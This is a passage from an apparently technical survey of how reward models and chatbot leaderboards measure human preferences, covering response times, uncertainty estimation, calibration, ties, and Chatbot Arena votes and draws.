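When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the choice probability barely changes, but the response time falls by almost half. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times therefore add the most information when choices are nearly unanimous, and little when preferences are weak. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves, for a simple class of reward models, that the variance of estimates grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if they use only choices, but linearly if they also use response times.

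Response times depend on caution as well as preference. A person with a higher barrier waits for more evidence, so they decide more slowly and more consistently. Doubling the barrier makes the preference look twice as strong when it is estimated from choice frequencies. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* instead divides the average choice (1 for A, −1 for B) by the average time, which makes the same preference look half as strong. Using both measures can separate caution from strength, but the estimated gap between the responses is still in units of the person's own noise.

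These advantages assume that people's decision times follow the model. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on a real collection of images but generated both the choices and the decision times from the drift-diffusion model. They also note that the time people need to take in the options may vary with the text. An annotator might read two long answers for a minute and then decide in two seconds, so a small error in estimating the reading time would hide any difference in the decision time.

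In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. They ranked each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trained a reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. This model performed poorly. Using the annotators' labels of "slight" or "clear" preference instead raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

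Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response time failed because MultiPref's annotators also answered other questions about each pair, which lengthened the recorded times. Agreement between annotators succeeded, but that doesn't show that it measures preference strength, since agreement reflects how often people choose a response.

Other studies find that annotators disagree more about judgments that take longer. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse. Longer reading times went with lower agreement between annotators. Rereading also takes time, but it went with higher agreement, perhaps because annotators often returned to their preferred response to check it before choosing. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which examined educational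 scoring, the correlation between response time and disagreement was 0.32, so response time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in disagreement.

Even a perfect measure of decision time would not show which differences matter, because annotators may reject a response with an obvious typo as quickly as one with dangerous medical advice.

### Measured strength and inferred strength

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the gaps DPO infers from choices match the payments. On held-out pairs, the payment-trained model's squared error was 55.9% lower than DPO's. This suggests that payments contain information that choices do not, but the test favors the payment-trained model, which was trained to minimize the same error. DPO would score badly even if its gaps were proportional to the payments but too large.

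They also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong because the payments are more concentrated around the center than a logistic distribution. This doesn't follow, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair and doesn't restrict how quality gaps vary from pair to pair.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, provide a broader comparison. In their experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. They ranked the versions, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. The payments were again hypothetical. The table shows each version's advantage over the basic chatbot, with the rankings converted into differences in log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures quality:

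| Version | Log-odds of being ranked first | Rating | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences and tailored to the user | +0.53 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | +0.47 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Given information about the user in its prompt | −0.22 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The rankings, ratings and payments put the versions in the same order and roughly agree on the relative sizes of the gaps. The second version's advantage is 89% as large as the first's in the rankings, 75% in the ratings and 77% in the payments. Ratings and payments agreed less closely for individual participants, identifying the same favorite 72.3% of the time. The version participants addressed first or wrote the most to was their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time.

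A bid for a subscription measures a chatbot's value relative to having no subscription, so bids for all the versions share a reference point, unlike payments to swap one response for another. Bids still can't distinguish a useless chatbot from a harmful one, because the lowest possible bid is $0.

The strength inferred from choices therefore seems a reasonable guide to average differences between chatbots, where trivial and important improvements are mixed together, but it is less reliable for deciding which individual improvements matter. In the 48 cases where DPO and payment-based training chose different models, annotators mostly preferred the payment-based choice. A direct test would have many people choose between the same two responses and state what the better one is worth to them. CardinalPrefs can't be used for this test because it has only one judgment per pair, which isn't enough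 to estimate the comparison probability.

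## Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Most reward models output one score per response, with no indication of how far to trust it. Researchers have built versions that also estimate uncertainty, but the word covers three different outputs:

| Output | What it describes | What happens with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison probability | How often annotators would choose A over B | It settles at the true share, which may be near one half |
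| Spread of quality | How much a response's quality varies between annotators | It settles at the true spread, which may be large |
| Doubt from limited data | How far the estimates may be from what unlimited data would give | It shrinks to zero |

Suppose three reward models, trained on the same data from different random starting points, predict that A beats B with probabilities of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. For another pair they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.50 for both pairs, but collecting more comparisons would help much more with the second pair.

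*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, describes a standard way to separate the two cases. If A wins with probability p, the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.50. This variance equals the variance of the models' predictions plus the average of each model's own p(1 − p). For the second pair the two parts are 0.107 and 0.143, so disagreement between the models accounts for 43% of the uncertainty, compared with less than 0.1% for the first pair.

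Neither figure shows whether annotators disagree with each other. *RewardUQ* follows the usual Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has one fixed quality and that all the randomness comes from the choice between responses, so the model cannot represent quality that varies between annotators.

### A spread for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for finding hidden disagreement, gives each response a range of qualities. In its simplest version the range is a normal distribution. Let A's quality have mean a and standard deviation s, and let B's have mean b and standard deviation t. The model draws one quality for each response, and the higher one wins. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean a − b and variance s² + t², so

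P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / √(s² + t²)).

If every response has the same spread, this is Thurstone's model. When the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the probability is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. If B's spread rises to 3, the probability falls to Φ(0.32), or 0.62.

Compared with the narrow spreads, the wide one raises the training penalty from 0.27 to 0.47 when A wins and lowers it from 1.43 to 0.98 when B wins. A wide spread therefore lowers the average penalty for responses whose comparisons often go against the prediction.

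One pair cannot show whether the gap is small or the spread is large:

| Mean gap | Spreads | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 1 and 1 | 0.62 |

Comparing a response with several others can help separate its mean from its spread. Suppose A beats B 62% of the time, and we know that B has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A may have a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 1, or a mean of 1 and a spread of 3. Now compare A with a stronger response, C, which has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1. A beats C 14% of the time under the first explanation and 38% under the second. A response with a wide spread does worse against weak rivals, and better against strong ones, than a response with the same mean and a narrow spread.

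In practice B's and C's spreads are unknown too. With n responses, there are 2n − 2 unknowns after fixing the zero point and the unit, and n(n − 1)/2 comparison probabilities. Four responses give six of each, and fewer give more unknowns than probabilities, so at least four are necessary. Even with four or more, the method fails if all the means are equal, because every probability is then one half whatever the spreads are. The indifferent population and the two opposed camps described earlier therefore still cannot be distinguished.

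Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the model has to learn from similar texts which kinds of responses, such as borderline answers to dangerous questions, get unpredictable verdicts whatever they are compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the estimated spreads are accurate.

The formula also treats the qualities of A and B as independent, even though one annotator judges both and some opinions affect both equally. If two medical answers recommend the same drug and annotators disagree about it, their disagreement cancels in the comparison, as the single annotator's doubt did earlier, so the model doesn't learn it. The estimated spreads for both answers can therefore be narrow even when annotators disagree completely about whether either is safe.

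### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. Annotators had been told to choose the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. A model could often predict from the prompt which instruction they had been given, because most of the dangerous requests were in the harmlessness part. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

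They measured the effect of the missing instruction with explained variance:

explained variance = variance of the mean qualities / (variance of the mean qualities + average squared spread).

If the mean qualities of different responses have a variance of 4 and the average squared spread is 1, explained variance is 0.8. The researchers trained the normal version and a categorical version, which assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced levels of quality:

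| Training data | Explained variance, normal version | Explained variance, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without the instruction | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance fell in both versions when the instructions were mixed, which is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict nobody recorded. But the number means little without a baseline, because the categorical version scored 0.53 on harmlessness data alone, the same as the normal version on the mixed data. The relabeling also made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data.

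The researchers then checked whether the spreads could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. "Low quantile" in the table means the researchers scored each response by the quality it has a 1% chance of falling below. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

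| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

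Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a spread of 2, because it is helpful but dangerous, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its low quantile is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal. The improvement came entirely from scoring answers by this low quantile, since both new models did worse than standard training when scored by their means. The categorical version's drop from 47 harmful choices to 25 is unlikely to be chance, but the normal version's drop from 47 to 38 could be.

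Caution has a downside when disagreement doesn't indicate danger. In the college example, information about financial aid has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. Even a model that had learned these utilities perfectly would reject the information if it used a low quantile, because most students are slightly worse off with it. Using a low quantile protects users from responses that are terrible for some of them, but it also rules out responses that are valuable to a minority and a minor nuisance to the rest.

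### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

The usual way to estimate uncertainty due to limited data is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models with different random starting points. The average of their scores is used as the final score, and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Training many large models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* put 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model, or trained eight sets of small adjustments to it. For another method, it trained a single DPO model and scored each response 20 times, each time switching off a random part of the model's last layer.

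A Bayesian reward model instead calculates which scores remain plausible given the data. In the simplest version, a response's score is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text. Each weight starts with a normal distribution centered on zero. A comparison narrows the distributions only for the weights of features on which the two responses differ.

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features, topic and clarity. Both weights start with a variance of 1, and the 99 training pairs each differ by 1 in clarity and not at all in topic. In the simplified calculation that *RewardUQ* uses, the variance of the clarity weight falls to 1/100, while that of the topic weight stays at 1. Consider two responses that both have a topic value of 3, with clarity values of 1 and 0. Each score has a standard deviation of about 3, almost all of it from the topic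 weight. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because the topic terms cancel.

Ensembles have the same problem in a less visible form. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, so each member of an ensemble can end up with its own arbitrary offset:

| Member | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 1 |
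| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All three ensemble members predict that A wins with probability 0.73, but their raw scores suggest near-total uncertainty. Within two standard deviations of the mean, A's score ranges from −7 to 9 and B's from −8 to 8. If we treated these ranges as independent, the gap between the scores could be anywhere from −15 to 17, which would allow almost any comparison probability.

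Offsets can also hide real disagreement. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 4 and the members' independent disagreement about a response has a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation is 4.12, compared with 4 if there were no real disagreement. A developer who sends the most uncertain responses to annotators would then mostly be selecting prompts with large offsets.

The solution is to calculate the gap within each member before measuring the spread. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) use the equivalent formula

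variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

In the example this is 16 + 16 − 32, or 0. *RewardUQ* instead trains its ensembles with a penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair. In the example, this pushes every member toward scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the offsets. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

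Centering makes the standard deviations useful for comparing responses, but the scores still don't measure absolute quality.

### What calibration tests show

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar values, find the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If predictions of 0.9 come true 80% of the time, the difference for that group is 0.10.

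*RewardUQ* trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The calibration error was typically below 0.10 for every method. The paper also counted how often a model was confidently right or confidently wrong, treating it as confident when the two responses' score ranges didn't overlap. The Bayesian method did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one dataset.

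The choice of starting model often mattered more than the method. The two methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Those starting models were trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so part of the gain probably comes from having far more data. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

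A model can easily achieve a low calibration error with uninformative predictions. Since *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both directions, a model that always predicts 0.5 would have an error of zero. The smaller models' predictions did cluster around 0.5.

Calibration also doesn't show which kind of uncertainty a model has learned. RewardBench designates one answer in each pair as better. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.73 in each of 100 pairs, and that answer is the designated one in 73 of them. The model is calibrated, but people might split 73 to 27 on every pair or agree unanimously on each. If they agree unanimously, 0.73 reflects how often the model is right and is a poor estimate of how often people would choose that answer. Testing whether the probability matches people's choices requires many people's judgments of the same pair.

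### Learning a distribution over ratings

Some reward models represent uncertainty as a probability distribution over ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model assign probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9 for each response. Training on comparisons maximizes the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other. If response A gets a 5 or an 8 with equal probability and response B always gets a 6, A gets the higher rating half the time.

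This calculation uses only the order of the ratings. If A got a 1 or a 3 and B always got a 2, A would still win half the time, so the model cannot learn from comparisons what a 6 means. Training also counts equal ratings as a failure. Two identical responses with all nine ratings equally likely would each beat the other 44% of the time, and training would push their ratings apart.

To give the scale a meaning, the researchers labelled the training responses "bad", "normal" or "good" and trained the model to rate bad responses from 1 to 3, normal ones from 4 to 6 and good ones from 7 to 9. The table shows results for a model with 32 billion parameters. The calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities of the three categories are from labels checked by GPT-4o and people, so it isn't comparable with the pairwise errors in *RewardUQ*.

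| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | not given |
| Comparisons | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| Comparisons and category labels | 5.2% | 88.9% |

The labels halved the calibration error but slightly lowered comparison accuracy on RewardBench. On another benchmark, which tests correctness, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3%. These results fit the idea that absolute quality is separate information, which a model can gain without getting much better at choosing between responses.

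Training on comparisons alone also improved calibration, which seems to contradict the argument that comparisons cannot teach a model what a 6 means. The likely explanation is that a language model already knows roughly how people use a nine-point scale, and the prompt gives it criteria for scoring. Training on comparisons can refine that knowledge even though it cannot supply it. On 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, the model trained only on comparisons generally rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below. Responses of middling quality would be a harder test.

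The paper interprets a wide distribution as a sign both that the model is unsure and that annotators disagree, but these can't be told apart from the distribution alone. A response with a 50% chance of scoring 2 and a 50% chance of scoring 8 may divide annotators into two camps, or it may contain a factual claim that the model cannot check. In the first case, a developer might ask which users the response is for, and in the second, someone should check the claim.

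### Choosing which pairs to compare

Uncertainty estimates can save money by directing annotators to the comparisons that would be most informative. Fathullah and Gales studied this with language models as annotators. For each of 100 articles, a model compared 16 summaries, which makes 240 possible comparisons when both orders count. Their preferred rule picks the pair whose current order is most likely to be wrong:

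P(order is wrong) = Φ(−gap / standard deviation of the gap).

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 7% chance of being in the wrong order. A pair with a gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 31% chance. The rule picks the second pair, although the first gap is more uncertain. An older rule picks the comparison expected to reduce the overall uncertainty most. The table shows how many comparisons each rule needed to reach 90% of the accuracy of the full set, with the small model Flan-T5 as the annotator:

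| Aspect of the summaries | Older rule | Chance of wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 83 | 28 |
| Relevance | 61 | 22 |
| Consistency | 39 | 18 |
| Fluency | 30 | 19 |

With other annotator models, the saving was closer to half. The choice of rule mattered even more in a test with 1,056 stories, where the program chose pairs in batches of 100 or 400. The older rule did worse than choosing at random because the pairs in each batch were too similar.

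These savings apply to recovering the annotator model's own ranking. Even with all 240 comparisons, Flan-T5's rankings had a correlation of only 0.42 with human scores. A ranking's estimated uncertainty was also a weak guide to its accuracy. When one ranking was drawn from the more accurate half and another from the less accurate half, comparing their uncertainties identified the better one about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Fathullah and Gales attribute part of the problem to overconfident judges.

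Combining the comparisons with the judge's ratings of each summary from 1 to 10 raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.43. The benefit was small, but the test measured only rankings, for which absolute ratings are least needed.

Teachers who grade essays by comparing them must also choose which pairs to compare. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on how noisy the judgments are. When judgments were fairly reliable, choosing the pairs with the least predictable outcomes worked best. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to make the gaps between estimated qualities large relative to their uncertainty ranked the items more accurately.

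Choosing pairs this way can make the results look too certain. Educational researchers often report reliability, the share of the variance in estimated scores that reflects real differences. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, reliability is 0.75. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning that adaptive selection inflates this figure. Early verdicts determine which pairs come next, so the comparisons are no longer independent. Jayasinghe and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge requires the program to choose some pairs at random.

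In the same simulations, replacing 30% of the verdicts with coin flips had little effect on the ranking at moderate noise, because coin flips shrink every estimated quality gap without changing the order. A comparison probability of 0.73 becomes 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.66, and the estimated gap falls from 1 to 0.67. Careless annotation can therefore seriously distort estimates of preference strength while leaving the ranking largely unchanged.

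Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, correct for this by estimating how often each annotator guesses:

P(A over B) = q × Bradley-Terry probability + (1 − q) × 0.5,

where q is the annotator's reliability. An annotator with q at 0.7 never picks the better item more than 85% of the time, however large the gap. In the reliability model discussed at the start, by contrast, a large enough gap makes any annotator almost certain. To test their method, Aczel and colleagues collected comparisons of compressed images from people they had not screened for care. The original image should have come first, and it did under their model but not under two rival versions of Bradley-Terry.

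That test has a right answer, so low reliability is a sensible explanation for dissent. The method can go wrong with matters of taste. Someone who consistently prefers what the majority rejects will get a q near zero, and the model will treat their votes as random. In the college example, it would discount the votes of low-income students, who have the most at stake.

### Questions with several correct answers

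A reward model should also recognize when answers are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 prompts that have several equally valid answers. One prompt is to name a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one. It earns further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

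| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Range of correct answers | Gap to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Model 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Both of these invented models rank brown last, but only the first passes the second part of the test. The second model would train a chatbot to say "red" every time, and would reward that habit more than replacing a wrong answer with "violet".

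Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores on this test ranged from 67.2 to 90.6:

| Model | Ties test | Average over all six parts of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 75.5 |
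| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. The model with the best average scored well below the leader on ties, so a model can be good at finding the best answer without giving equally good answers sensibly spaced scores.

The test measures only relative gaps between scores, so multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 would not change its result. Model 1 would still pass, even though its probability of preferring red to violet under the Bradley-Terry formula would rise from 0.69 to 0.9997.

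## Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena relies on visitors' votes, whereas RewardBench 2 uses answers that its makers have already sorted into right and wrong. Visitors write their own prompts, and the platform chooses which two models answer. Visitors then vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad" before they see the models' names. The site started in 2023 as a research project. The company that grew out of it, Arena (formerly LMArena), reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

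### From votes to a ranking

The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model, with scores scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of quality is then about 174 points, and a lead of 100 points means a comparison probability of 0.64.

That model doesn't allow for ties, so the platform has to convert them into wins and losses. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the platform counted each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. This is the half-win method, which shrinks the gaps between models. The platform has since replaced its ranking code. LMArena's announcement of the new software describes adjustments for the style of the answers and for models with few votes, but doesn't specify how the software counts ties or both-bad votes.

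Other users of the data count both-bad votes in different ways. Chen and colleagues, who found that voters were becoming pickier, treat a both-bad vote like a tie and give each model half a win. Two models that both fail on every prompt therefore get the same result as two that both succeed on every prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the platform's data, scores a tie as half a point and a both-bad vote as zero, the same as a loss.

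### What a confidence interval covers

The table shows the top four models in an example from *Arena-Rank*, the package LMArena uses to calculate its rankings. The example is based on votes released in July 2025. The last column applies a rule that Arena introduced in November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

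| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks within the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 | 2 to 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place is secure, but its lead is small. It is 26 points ahead of the second model, so its expected score against that model is 54%, counting a tie as half a win.

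The interval describes how much a score would vary if Arena drew new votes from the same visitors, with the same mix of prompts and opponents. It doesn't cover the chance that those visitors or prompts differ from the people and tasks a leaderboard reader cares about. In the votes Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, and 57% of the votes were on English prompts. More votes from the same visitors would narrow the intervals without making the visitors more representative.

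Votes are also not fully independent. When Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affect all the votes in a week, such as a change to the site, the standard error of their main trend rose from 0.07 to 0.18 points a month. That trend concerns both-bad votes, so the effect on leaderboard scores may be smaller.

Another error arises when developers test several versions of a model in private and release the one with the best score, since that score is partly luck. Arena estimates this boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it fades as new votes come in. Until then, the boost is about as large as the margins of error in the table.

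The intervals also don't measure what voters consider acceptable. LMArena tells visitors they may find that both responses "aren't up to your standards" and lets them decide. Visitors need a standard of acceptability to cast a both-bad vote, though not to compare two answers.

### Changing the top rank with a few votes

Some leads are much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Huang and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

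In both of those votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large influence in the Bradley-Terry model, because a vote's influence on a score is proportional to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. A loss to an opponent that the model was predicted to beat 95% of the time has nearly twice the influence of a loss to an equal.

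The finding is less alarming than it sounds. If two models met 1,000 times and one won 501 times, removing three of its wins would put the other ahead. But the margin of error is about 31 wins, so the original lead was too small to show which model is better. Basketball rankings have the same weakness. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions judged by experts. They suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions make its ranking more stable than Chatbot Arena's. But MT-Bench ranks only six models, so its ranking may be more stable because its top two models are further apart.

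In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top model on the same 57,477 votes by removing five votes or reversing three. They also tested a stricter criterion, which required the lower-ranked of two neighboring models to finish so far ahead that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Making the same number of changes at random barely affected the overall ranking.

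Confidence intervals therefore protect reasonably well against random variation in the votes, but less well against someone who chooses which votes to add or change. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred manipulated votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

### What draws indicate

More than a third of Chatbot Arena votes pick no winner. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these draws mean the two models are equally good. They used three sets of votes: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on web search and 30,000 on images. They went through each set in chronological order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings.

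A draw normally pulls two ratings together. If a model rated 1200 draws with one rated 1000, it scores 0.5 when the Elo system expected 0.76, so it loses points and its opponent gains them. Tang and colleagues found that skipping these updates improved the predictions, even though the results to be predicted still included draws:

| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
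| Bradley-Terry, updated after each vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. On the search votes, Bradley-Terry accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help, so the improvement came from ignoring draws. The improvement may not carry over to the leaderboard, which fits scores to all the votes at once instead of adjusting them one vote at a time.

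The researchers also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how common draws were, except that they were 4% to 11% less common in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

Tang and colleagues conclude that draws reflect the prompt more than equality between the models. The results for easy and objective prompts support this, but the weak effect of rating gaps is poor evidence against the standard tie models, which also predict a weak effect for models this close. If equal models tie 33% of the time, the predictions are:

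| Rating gap | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 31% | 32% |
| 200 | 25% | 30% |

Tang and colleagues probably counted both-bad votes as draws, although they describe voters as having three options and don't mention both-bad votes. Draws make up 30% to 40% of their data, and in the log that Chen and colleagues used, ties (18.7%) and both-bad votes (17.0%) together make up 35.7% of votes.

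If so, their draws combine two opposite verdicts, that both answers are good and that both are bad, which could hide real patterns. The first is more likely on easy prompts and the second on hard ones, so the two effects would partly cancel. This may be why only the easiest prompts stood out. Chen and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, with both-bad votes at 14.7% on easy English prompts and 17.2% on English prompts overall.

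Combining ties with both-bad votes would make draws a weaker sign that two answers are close in quality, because a both-bad vote also depends on how good the answers are. Voters rejected both answers 20.4% of the time for the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% for the strongest third. Skipping draws may improve a ranking's predictions, but if the draws include both-bad votes, it also discards the only votes that show whether the answers were acceptable.

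The standard tie models also fit the votes imperfectly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that their prediction errors on Chatbot Arena data are 10% to 20%, and that more flexible models predict votes better. The paper's own model lets the tie threshold vary between pairs of chatbots but not between prompts, although variation between prompts seems to matter more.

### Rising standards

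Both-bad votes are a useful measure of absolute quality only if voters' standards stay the same. To test whether they do, Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models that did not change. Each model was either a dated version that its developer had promised to keep fixed or one whose weights were public. The researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times, so the arrival of better models on the site could not create a trend.

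The both-bad share, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Most pairs were on the site for typically only about two months, so the long-term trend comes from many overlapping pairs. The share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month, among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months.

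Preferences between the models were much more stable. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, the estimated change in the stronger model's share of wins was zero, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.9 points. That share had fallen in the first months of the data, in 2023, when there were few votes and few models, so the evidence of stability comes mainly from 2024.

Comparisons therefore show progress that the share of both-bad votes does not. A model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. But the both-bad share of all votes, including those on new models, was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

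These trends also provide a test of the grounded Rao-Kupper model, in which a higher standard has the same effect as lowering both models' qualities. Take a pair whose votes match the 2024 averages, and lower both qualities by about 1 unit, enough to produce the observed rise in both-bad votes:

| Change during 2024, in percentage points | Observed | Grounded model |
|---|---|---|
| Both bad | +14.1 | +14.1 |
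| Tie | +0.4 | −5.8 |
| One answer wins | −14.5 | −8.3 |
| Stronger model's share of wins | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The model correctly predicts that the stronger model's share of wins stays almost constant, but it also predicts a drop in ties that did not happen. The 95% interval for the change in ties runs from about −3.8 to +4.6 points. This test is rough because it uses one average pair to represent thousands of different ones. Still, it suggests that a higher standard does more than shift both qualities by the same amount.

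Rising standards can also distort a ranking based only on comparisons, if it counts both-bad votes as half-wins. Suppose the stronger model always gets two thirds of the wins:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| One answer wins | 64% | 50% |
| Tie | 19% | 19% |
| Both bad | 17% | 31% |
| Score gap, counting ties and both-bad votes as half-wins | 75 | 58 |
| Score gap, counting only wins | 120 | 120 |

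The stronger model's lead shrinks by almost a quarter, even though neither model has changed and voters prefer the stronger one as often as before.

### Prompts, models or voters

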